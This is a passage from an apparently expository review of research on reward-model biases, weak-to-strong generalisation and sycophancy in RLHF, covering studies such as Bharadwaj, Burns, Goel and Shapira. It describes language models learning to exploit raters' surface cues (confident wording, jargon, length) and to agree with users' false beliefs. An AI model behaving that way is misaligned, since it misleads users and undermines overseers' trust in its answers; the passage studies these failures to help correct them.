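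On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely between features. People and models both favoured structure. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about one pair in eight.

Jargon was different. People chose the version with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in close to half (47.5%). At those rates, the two would have conflicted in 49% of pairs if their choices had been unrelated. They conflicted in more than half, so the models' choices on jargon were no use for predicting people's. The models favored vagueness, choosing the vague version in about 61% of pairs and again conflicting with the human majority in more than half.

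So it is mainly the models that favor jargon and vagueness, at least compared with these raters. For vagueness, the raters were three specialists who knew the study's purpose. An online worker with no background in the subject might well like a broad overview, and might not notice how few specific claims it makes.

The human results on length conflict with votes on the Arena, where longer answers win more often. People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, whereas the reward models chose it in 60.1%. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which produces padding, while naturally long answers often contain more information. Another is that having to write down a reason made the online workers more careful than casual Arena visitors. If the first explanation is right, part of the Arena's length coefficient reflects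 content that people value.

Some of the measured conflict is noise. The paper scores a unanimous verdict as 100% agreement and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so three raters choosing between two answers at random would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 86% for vagueness and 81% for structure, but only 72% for length and 74% for agreement with the user. They could also call a tie, which lowers these figures a little. Even so, the majority verdict on a single length pair is a weak standard for judging a model.

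Miscalibration also can't detect a mistake that people and models share. Structure has the best score of the five because people like lists as much as the models do. If a list led both to overlook the same false claim, the measure would count that as agreement.

### Where the reward models got the preference

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of labelled answer pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

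They also measured how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but it is just as important that people on average leaned slightly against these features while the models leaned towards them.

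Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models may have amplified small imbalances in the training data. The figures don't show whether this happened, partly because skew measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced the 65.5% preference exactly would score a structured answer 0.64 above an otherwise equal unstructured one. It would then prefer the structured answer in every such pair, giving a skew of 100%. A model's skew can therefore be well above the rate in the labels even if the model hasn't amplified the preference.

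The labels and the later judgements may also reflect different situations. The labels slightly favour jargon, but the online workers rejected it in four pairs out of five. In ordinary answers, technical terms may tend to accompany expert content, which would earn those answers better labels. But people may prefer plain words when the content stays the same. A reward model that learned to associate technical terms with better labels would get the rewritten pairs wrong even if it had not exaggerated any pattern in its data.

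The paper also doesn't establish how many of the labels came from people. It calls them human, but the collection merges several datasets. The developers' paper on the next version, Skywork-Reward-V2, has "human-AI synergy" in its title. If AI judges supplied many of the original labels, some of the preference for lists and jargon passed from one model to another, and the 65.5% only partly measures what people chose.

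### Repair by counterexample

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds made-up examples that break the link between a feature and a good label. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, keeping the label the same. In one such pair, for example, a good plain answer would be preferred to a bad answer full of jargon. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to change the models' behaviour.

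Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
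| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For length, the models agreed with people on hardly any more pairs. They chose the longer answer less often overall but had not learned when people think length helps. However, the majority votes on length were unreliable, which would hide some real progress.

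For structure, the repair may have made the models worse by the study's own standard, although the interval is also consistent with no change. The models' preference for structure already matched people's, and training on the new examples reduced it below that level. This is predictable because the feature belongs to the losing answer in every made-up pair, so the simplest thing for the model to learn is to mark down any answer that has it. That brings the model closer to people when they dislike the feature but creates a disagreement when they like it, and a gold label would be needed to tell whether the model or the people had the better judgement.

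When the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models' general accuracy, fell by only about 0.9%.

### Removing a cue from inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its activation $h$, and computes the score from it. To find the part that represents length, the researchers took the average activation for wordy answers and subtracted the average for concise answers to the same questions. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$, known as a probe. They then replaced each activation with

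$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $p \cdot h$ measures how far the activation points in the probe's direction. With $\alpha = 1$ that component disappears, and the score can no longer depend on it.

The length test used school mathematics problems, where a longer answer can be just as correct as a shorter one. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

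None of the five reward models managed this, but they erred in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, and usually chose the correct one when it was padded, because the model favored long answers. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded, and sometimes chose a concise wrong one instead. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length and seem to have overcorrected. A cue's effect can therefore reverse between generations of reward models, and we can no longer safely assume that a reward model favors long answers because voters do.

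Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. The researchers also tested this change under best-of-N with 64 candidate answers per prompt. On general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose very slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

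Fein and colleagues also found that reward models rely on confident wording, the cue that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Here the researchers did know which answers were right, and they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. All five reward models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. After the researchers removed the hedging direction, the models preferred hedged wording more often on questions they got wrong and still preferred direct wording on questions they got right.

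A stronger correction sometimes made results worse. In a related test, the researchers attached a stated confidence level (low, medium or high) to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on questions it could answer correctly. For one model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. The second model already used stated confidence sensibly, so removing the cue discarded information.

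Other biases were harder to correct this way. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues think these styles are too entangled with content for a single direction to capture. Their main tests did not cover lists or jargon, so they do not show whether a probe could correct the preference for structure that people and models share.

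### When a repair moves the bias

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by several of the same researchers, shows in full training runs that successfully fixing one problem can cause others. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. In runs without the penalty, the model's stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before training. This is evidence against any simple version of the third claim, because optimising against a reward model did not by itself make the model more confident.

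As the length penalty rose to its highest setting, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The researchers attribute this to correlations between features such as length and confidence, which lead a model that can no longer gain reward from one to rely on the other. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words. Some of the accuracy loss may instead come from shorter answers leaving less room to work a question out, though accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

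This could make things worse for a team that collects human ratings. Padding is easy to see, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters mostly rejected it. If the model's added confidence shows in the wording of its answers as well as in the numbers it states, raters would see less padding but more confident wording, and crowdworkers missed most factual errors when answers were worded confidently.

The usual tests would not reveal the exchange. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-examined an earlier repair that estimates the average effect of length on reward and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares, four of the five reward models now penalised length on general requests, three of them more strongly than they had favoured or penalised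 it before. The probe method did better in the same kind of test, with a gain on four of the five reward models.

The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy produces once it trains against the repaired reward, and the same repair can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. They therefore recommend running a short optimisation against the repaired reward model and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to rule out that the bias had moved.

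## Equally accurate labels, different mistakes: which errors a model copies

Two sets of labels can contain the same number of mistakes and still produce very different models. If the mistakes cluster on confidently worded answers, a model can learn that pattern, but random mistakes give it no pattern to learn. To test how much this matters, researchers need to vary the pattern of mistakes while keeping accuracy the same. They can do this by generating the labels with a computer, since people can't make specific mistakes on demand.

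Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made labels of this kind for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied what would happen when people had to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small language model, the *supervisor*, stood in for the people. It learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the *student*, learned from those labels and usually did better than its supervisor, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation.

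To put a number on the improvement, they also trained the large model on correct answers and treated its score as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies all of the supervisor's mistakes scores 0. On standard language tasks, the largest students often scored above 0.5. On the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually scored only about 0.1. The human rater's choice counted as the correct label in those comparisons, so these results can't show the raters' own mistakes.

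The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old, but one appendix is still of interest. In it, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which examples had errors.

### Mistakes the student can and cannot predict

The first experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input without changing the model. The researchers recorded these numbers as a mid-sized model processed SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor probe received only some of the numbers and the student probe received all of them, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisor's judgements, including mistakes, by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor learned from 10,000 examples and labelled the other 13,000.

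The student barely improved on this supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right, so it had learned many of the mistakes.

Next, the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with the correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy was the same as before. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they took a supervisor that saw 300 of the numbers and randomly flipped some of its labels. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones.

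Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels in any group of similar questions are right. Unless it memorises individual questions, a student model then matches the most labels by always answering correctly. But if the wrong labels belong to the 200 longest questions, a student that always answers correctly matches only 800 labels. Training favours a student that reverses its answers to those long questions, because it matches all 1,000.

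Real raters fall between these extremes, missing some of the errors that come with a cue and catching others. Suppose they mark single answers as right or wrong, and the model can recognise factual errors for itself. If the raters miss 40% of the errors in confident answers, they still label most of those errors "wrong", and a model that always predicts the more common label will catch them all. If they miss 90%, the same model will approve them all, which is worse than the raters did. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed at least 90% of the errors in assertive answers but perhaps fewer than half in tentative ones, so training could plausibly amplify their mistakes on assertive answers and correct those on tentative ones. A reward model produces a score instead of a verdict, so even a 40% miss rate raises the score of a confident error above that of an error raters always catch.

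Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of the argument for linear students with unlimited data. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. Measured as average squared error,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

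where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. A floor of 2 and an error that splits into parts of 4 and 1 give these figures: the student ends up with $2+1$ if it can represent only the small part, and with $2+4$, worse than its supervisor, if it can represent only the large one.

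Li and Cai also prove that the supervisors' labels alone, however many there are, can't in general reveal which supervisor will produce the better student. Somebody has to check a sample of answers against the truth. A team that collects ratings therefore can't predict what a model will learn from them just by knowing that agreement between raters is high, or even how accurate the ratings are. The proofs cover squared error and linear students, and the experiments used only synthetic data.

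### Flipping the longest prompts, and giving the answer away

Burns and colleagues then moved from probes to fully trained language models. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a particular small model. The small model produced one set. They made each of the others by flipping some of the correct labels: a random selection, those for the longest prompts, those for the shortest prompts, those a well-trained large model was least sure about, or those it was most confidently right about.

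PGR varied widely between these sets, although the labels were equally accurate. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's own labels often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. Students began learning the mistakes much sooner when these were on the longest prompts.

Length is one of the surface cues that sway human raters, but flipped labels are an unusual form of bias because they turn right into wrong as often as wrong into right. A rater who likes long answers errs in one direction, by approving too many of them. That bias is simpler for a model to learn, since the model only has to raise the score of long answers, not reverse its judgement. The experiment may therefore understate how quickly a model would learn a rater's liking for length. The experiment also concerned the length of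 the prompt rather than the answer, and no person had found those prompts hard to judge.

In the last experiment, the researchers made copying as easy as possible by stating the supervisor's label in every prompt and asking the student what it thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks.

They repeated this with the *confidence loss*, which adds a term to the training goal that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. This method had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks. With the supervisor's label in the prompt, PGR averaged 0.046, although the students still recovered a worthwhile part of the gap on several tasks.

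An answer contains the cue that swayed the rater, though it doesn't normally contain the rater's verdict. If raters always approved confident answers, the label could be predicted from the wording as reliably as from the added sentence. In practice the wording predicts the label imperfectly, so a real surface cue should do less damage than the added sentence did in this experiment, but more than random mistakes do.

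### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

A result in the main part of the paper seems to show the opposite. When the labels came unaltered from a small model, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to fit them.

The student models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if they share errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students shared a smaller proportion of their supervisor's mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced it further.

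The amount of training explains part of this. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should reproduce its supervisor exactly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues used limited data and few passes through it, so their students stopped well short of exact imitation. Even so, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-model data often rose and then started to fall before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR there and about 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that moment requires knowing the right answers.

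More labels do not always hurt, though. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses students that have more random features than their supervisors and finds two situations. In one, the student improves on the supervisor only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. In the other, the student's size filters out the mistakes, and extra labels help once the student is large enough.

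The errors a student copies also depend on what it already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its supervisor while keeping what it already knows about a harder part that the supervisor never learned. The paper also studies supervisors that have fitted some of the noise in their training data. A student whose training penalises complicated solutions can filter out that noise, but it can't outperform a supervisor whose own training already penalised them enough.

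Larger student models should copy fewer of the mistakes in their labels when those mistakes are irregular, the labels are limited and the task is familiar from earlier training. They should copy more when the mistakes follow a simple rule or when training continues until the model fits the labels closely. A small language model's errors are closer to the irregular kind, since they depend on many details of how that model represents each question, while a preference for long or confident answers is closer to a simple rule.

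Burns and colleagues give another reason for caution about applying the result to people. Their student models had probably never learned anything that would help them imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may represent human judgement very well. A capable model may therefore predict a person's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a small example with real people, in which five annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, and prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave a lower score. This test used prompting rather than training, but it shows that people can agree completely and still supply poor labels.

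### When supervisor and student err alike

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether the overlap between two models' mistakes predicts how much one can learn from the other. Plain agreement is a poor measure of overlap, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

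$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what it would be if the models kept their accuracies but made errors independently. If two models are each right on 90% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5 and they are both wrong on 5.5%, which is more than half of each model's mistakes. With more than two options, $\kappa_p$ also distinguishes choosing the same wrong option from choosing different wrong ones.

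Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Students gained less when their mistakes before training were more like their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, it weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically reliable.

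They also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right after training on true labels. When the student was trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it still got 71.9% of these questions right. Because the tasks have two possible answers, it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Training on the supervisor's labels also led the student to correct answers on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong after training on true labels.

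These results are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody knows how to make a model less like another without also changing its abilities. CAPA also measures how similar two models' mistakes already are, while the idea of a shared cue depends on how easily one model can learn to predict the other's mistakes. For example, a reward model that starts with no preference for lists can still learn one from raters who prefer them.

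The measure is more directly relevant when a model judges its own answers or those of a similar model. Goel and colleagues asked nine AI judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held for all nine after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In a comparison of 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them, so the judges on an AI panel may share errors.

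Goel and colleagues' result is consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because the two studies compared different pairs of models. Burns and colleagues compared larger and larger students with the same small supervisor, so the two models became less alike. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, which is the situation of a developer who replaces human raters with a strong AI judge.

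### The same mistake on every prompt

A surface cue such as a confident tone can hide an error in the answer to almost any question, whether it asks for a date or a dosage. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this generality matters during reinforcement learning, using a task small enough to track the probability of every possible answer.

A tiny language model with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which makes 64 prompts. An automatic checker rewarded the correct product but also accepted one wrong answer on each prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's error rate. The wrong answers ranged from a different one for each prompt to a single one, such as 11, for all 64.

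In theory, this should make no difference. If training reaches the exact solution of its usual objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other. So if 12.8% of the rewarded answers are wrong before training, 12.8% should be wrong afterwards.

Real training adjusts one set of weights, shared by all prompts, in small steps. If the checker accepts 11 on every prompt, each reward for 11 also makes the model more likely to give that answer on the other prompts. If the checker accepts 11 on only one prompt, the model is penalised for it on the other 63, which makes it less likely to answer 11 on the one where it is rewarded. After training, 2.5% of rewarded answers were wrong when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, compared with 16.0% when it accepted the same one for all prompts. The model's true accuracy was 97.4% in the first case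 and 84.0% in the second. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, so that training on one prompt could not affect the others.

The drop to 2.5% was consistent across runs at this setting, but the rise to 16.0% was not: the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. With larger training steps, the shared mistake's share of the rewarded answers rose by 60 percentage points on average. Still larger steps amplified even the mistakes that only one prompt accepted.

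To test repairs, Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted both kinds of wrong answer, then fixed one kind or the other, removing the same number of errors each time. Fixing the mistake that all prompts shared left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than fixing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate with larger training steps. The checker's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed a problem.

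If this carries over to human feedback, errors that raters miss because of confident wording could do more harm than equally common errors that they miss for reasons specific to one question. That is a large extrapolation, though, because the shared mistake here was a single two-digit string that the researchers had planted in the model beforehand. Confident wording can appear in many different answers, and no one has tested whether training spreads it from prompt to prompt in the same way.

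### Telling the model how its rater errs

If a model learns predictable mistakes in the labels because they help it match those labels, one remedy is to give it another way to predict the mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, so the model can attribute a biased label to a biased evaluator. When people use the finished model, the prompt describes an evaluator without the bias.

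In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant. Before training, the model treated opposing requests even-handedly in 82.0% of cases. Training without descriptions of the slant lowered this to 49.8%. When the training prompts stated the slant and the final prompt asked for an unbiased article, the figure was 64.8%, so this method prevented a little under half of the drop. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not help. The scores came from an AI judge in the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have influenced the figures.

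The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Accepting a wrong answer earned a reward that varied from 0.5 to 1.5 with the evaluator's "suggestibility", while rejecting it always earned 1, so on average the model gained nothing by checking the sum. With ordinary training, it accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. When each prompt stated the suggestibility and a final prompt set it to zero, it accepted 21.6%. That figure is an average over nine runs. Six learned to use the description, and the other three remained as agreeable as before.

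Both experiments gave the model an accurate description of the bias in every example. To do the same with human raters, researchers would first have to measure how much confident wording sways each person or group, which again requires answers whose correctness is known.

### Separating the rater's cue from the model's

None of the studies described here separately varies how easy a cue is to pick up for people and for the model. Several come close by varying only one of the two. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) varied how easy the cue was for the model. In pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, one solution, chosen at random, was given extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. Methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without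 reliable labels did worst when the added feature was the one most salient to the model. The experiment involved no human raters.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used models as both student and supervisor, and varied the student's sensitivity to a misleading feature while holding the supervisor's fixed. In their theory and simulations, the student gained less the more similarly the two models represented the feature. They also ran tests on photographs, such as birds on typical and untypical backgrounds. The supervisor had learned to rely on the background, and it labelled new images for the student. Including more images with untypical backgrounds among them, an obvious precaution, reduced the student's gain, presumably because the supervisor labelled those worst.

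In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated items that are hard for people only, for machines only or for both. These are the right items for studying which errors a model copies, but Chew and Williams used them to test a statistical correction for labelling errors and did not train a model on the labels.

Researchers could run a direct test using layout, which is easy to remove. They would show some raters answers with headings and lists, and show others the same answers as plain text. They would then train reward models on each set of labels, with and without the layout, and check every model against gold labels. If the layout makes raters miss errors but the reward model is given only plain text, the raters' mistakes should be closer to random relative to the model's input and partly average out. The model should learn these mistakes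 in full only when both it and the raters are given the layout. The result would be harder to interpret if the missing layout could be predicted from the words, for instance because answers with lists also tend to be long.

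## Agreement with the user: from biased votes to a biased model

Agreement with the user is a surface cue, since a rater can spot it without checking any fact. Developers can strip the headings and lists from an answer without changing its claims, but they can't do the same with agreement, which depends on those claims. In an example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. One reply opens by telling the user they are basically right, and the other opens with a correction. Anyone can see from the question and the opening lines which reply agrees, but working out that the correction is right takes some knowledge of physiology.

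Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model affirms a belief that it should have corrected. Agreement is often a sign that an answer is correct, though. If users are right about most of what they say, most answers that agree with them are right too, and a rater who favours agreement makes mistakes mainly when the user is wrong.

Agreement also differs from length because it depends on the question as well as the answer. The same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another, so a program can't count agreement the way it counts words. Balancing a dataset between, say, left-wing and right-wing users doesn't help either, because raters can reward agreement with both.

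### Early evidence from raters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement raised a 50% chance to about 56% at most.

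As with confident wording, training could amplify even a preference this small. With $\beta = 0.25$, training would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 53%.

Real training had less uniform effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers less often repeated users' mistakes or agreed with their wrong guesses. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

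Another of their experiments did have a gold label. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that explained why it was wrong. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconceptions, so they made mistakes because some of the false answers were convincing, not because they wanted to hear that they were right.

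### How a reward gap changes behaviour

Optimisation reduced agreement in some of these tests and increased it in others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out what determines whether agreement rises or falls. They start from the exact solution of the usual training goal. This solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, $e^{s\,r(x,y)}$, where $s = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, and divides by $Z$, the average weight of the starting model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

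Now let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{s r}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, $p$ is the share that agreed before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases if $m_1 > m_0$ and decreases if $m_1 < m_0$.

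Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a false belief, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correction. At strength 1, an agreeing answer has $e^1 = 2.72$ times the weight of a correction, and the share of agreeing answers becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7} = 54\%$$

At strength 2 the relative weight is 7.39 and the share is 76%. The final share also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of answers agreed at first, the same reward would raise this to 2.7% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 2. Training therefore adds few such answers if the model hardly ever endorses a false belief to begin with.

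When optimisation is weak, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, so the change is approximately $s\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. A developer can estimate $\Delta$ by scoring a sample of each kind of answer.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the lead in reward.

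### How votes create the gap

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices, and in particular from *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices in a bias statistic,

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ agrees, $y_0$ corrects, and the average runs over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough of them, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. The one-unit gap in the example corresponds to raters choosing agreement 73% of the time in every mixed pair.

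Agreement can become less common even when most raters prefer it. $B$ averages log-odds, not votes, so a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that four in five agreeing answers win 70% of votes against any correction, while the fifth makes an absurd claim and wins only 2%. Agreement gets 56% of the votes overall, but $B$ is $0.8 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 3.89 = -0.10$, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces the share of agreeing answers. The researchers prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of unanimity.

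Under stronger optimisation, the mean gap doesn't determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. At strength 1, agreement in this example rises from 30% to 44%, because the absurd answers almost disappear and the popular agreeing ones become more common. In a second example, all agreeing answers are alike and one correction in five is outstanding. The outstanding corrections win 98% of votes against an agreeing answer, and the other corrections win 30%. Agreement still gets 56% of the votes and the mean gap $B$ is still −0.10, but at strength 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 4%. A developer who knew only how often raters chose agreement couldn't tell the two situations apart.

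However, real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07. They also prove how large $B$ must be to rule this out. For example, if no mixed pair is more lopsided than 90 to 10 and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. But estimating $B$ directly would require several votes on each pair, because a single vote gives almost no information about the odds.

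### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested the link between reward gaps and behaviour on factual questions. In some prompts the user added a tentative guess, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human choices then scored the answers.

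The average reward was higher for agreement than for correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts, the average reward was higher for correction, so the theory predicts that optimisation will make the policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

As predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the chosen answers agree with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. These answers came from a different model than the ones used to measure the gaps, so the gaps were not specific to the original answers. But the same reward model measured the gaps and chose the answers, so some success was to be expected. A model trained with RLHF also agreed more often than its starting model across the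 full set of prompts, but this is weaker evidence about the mechanism because the training changed much else.

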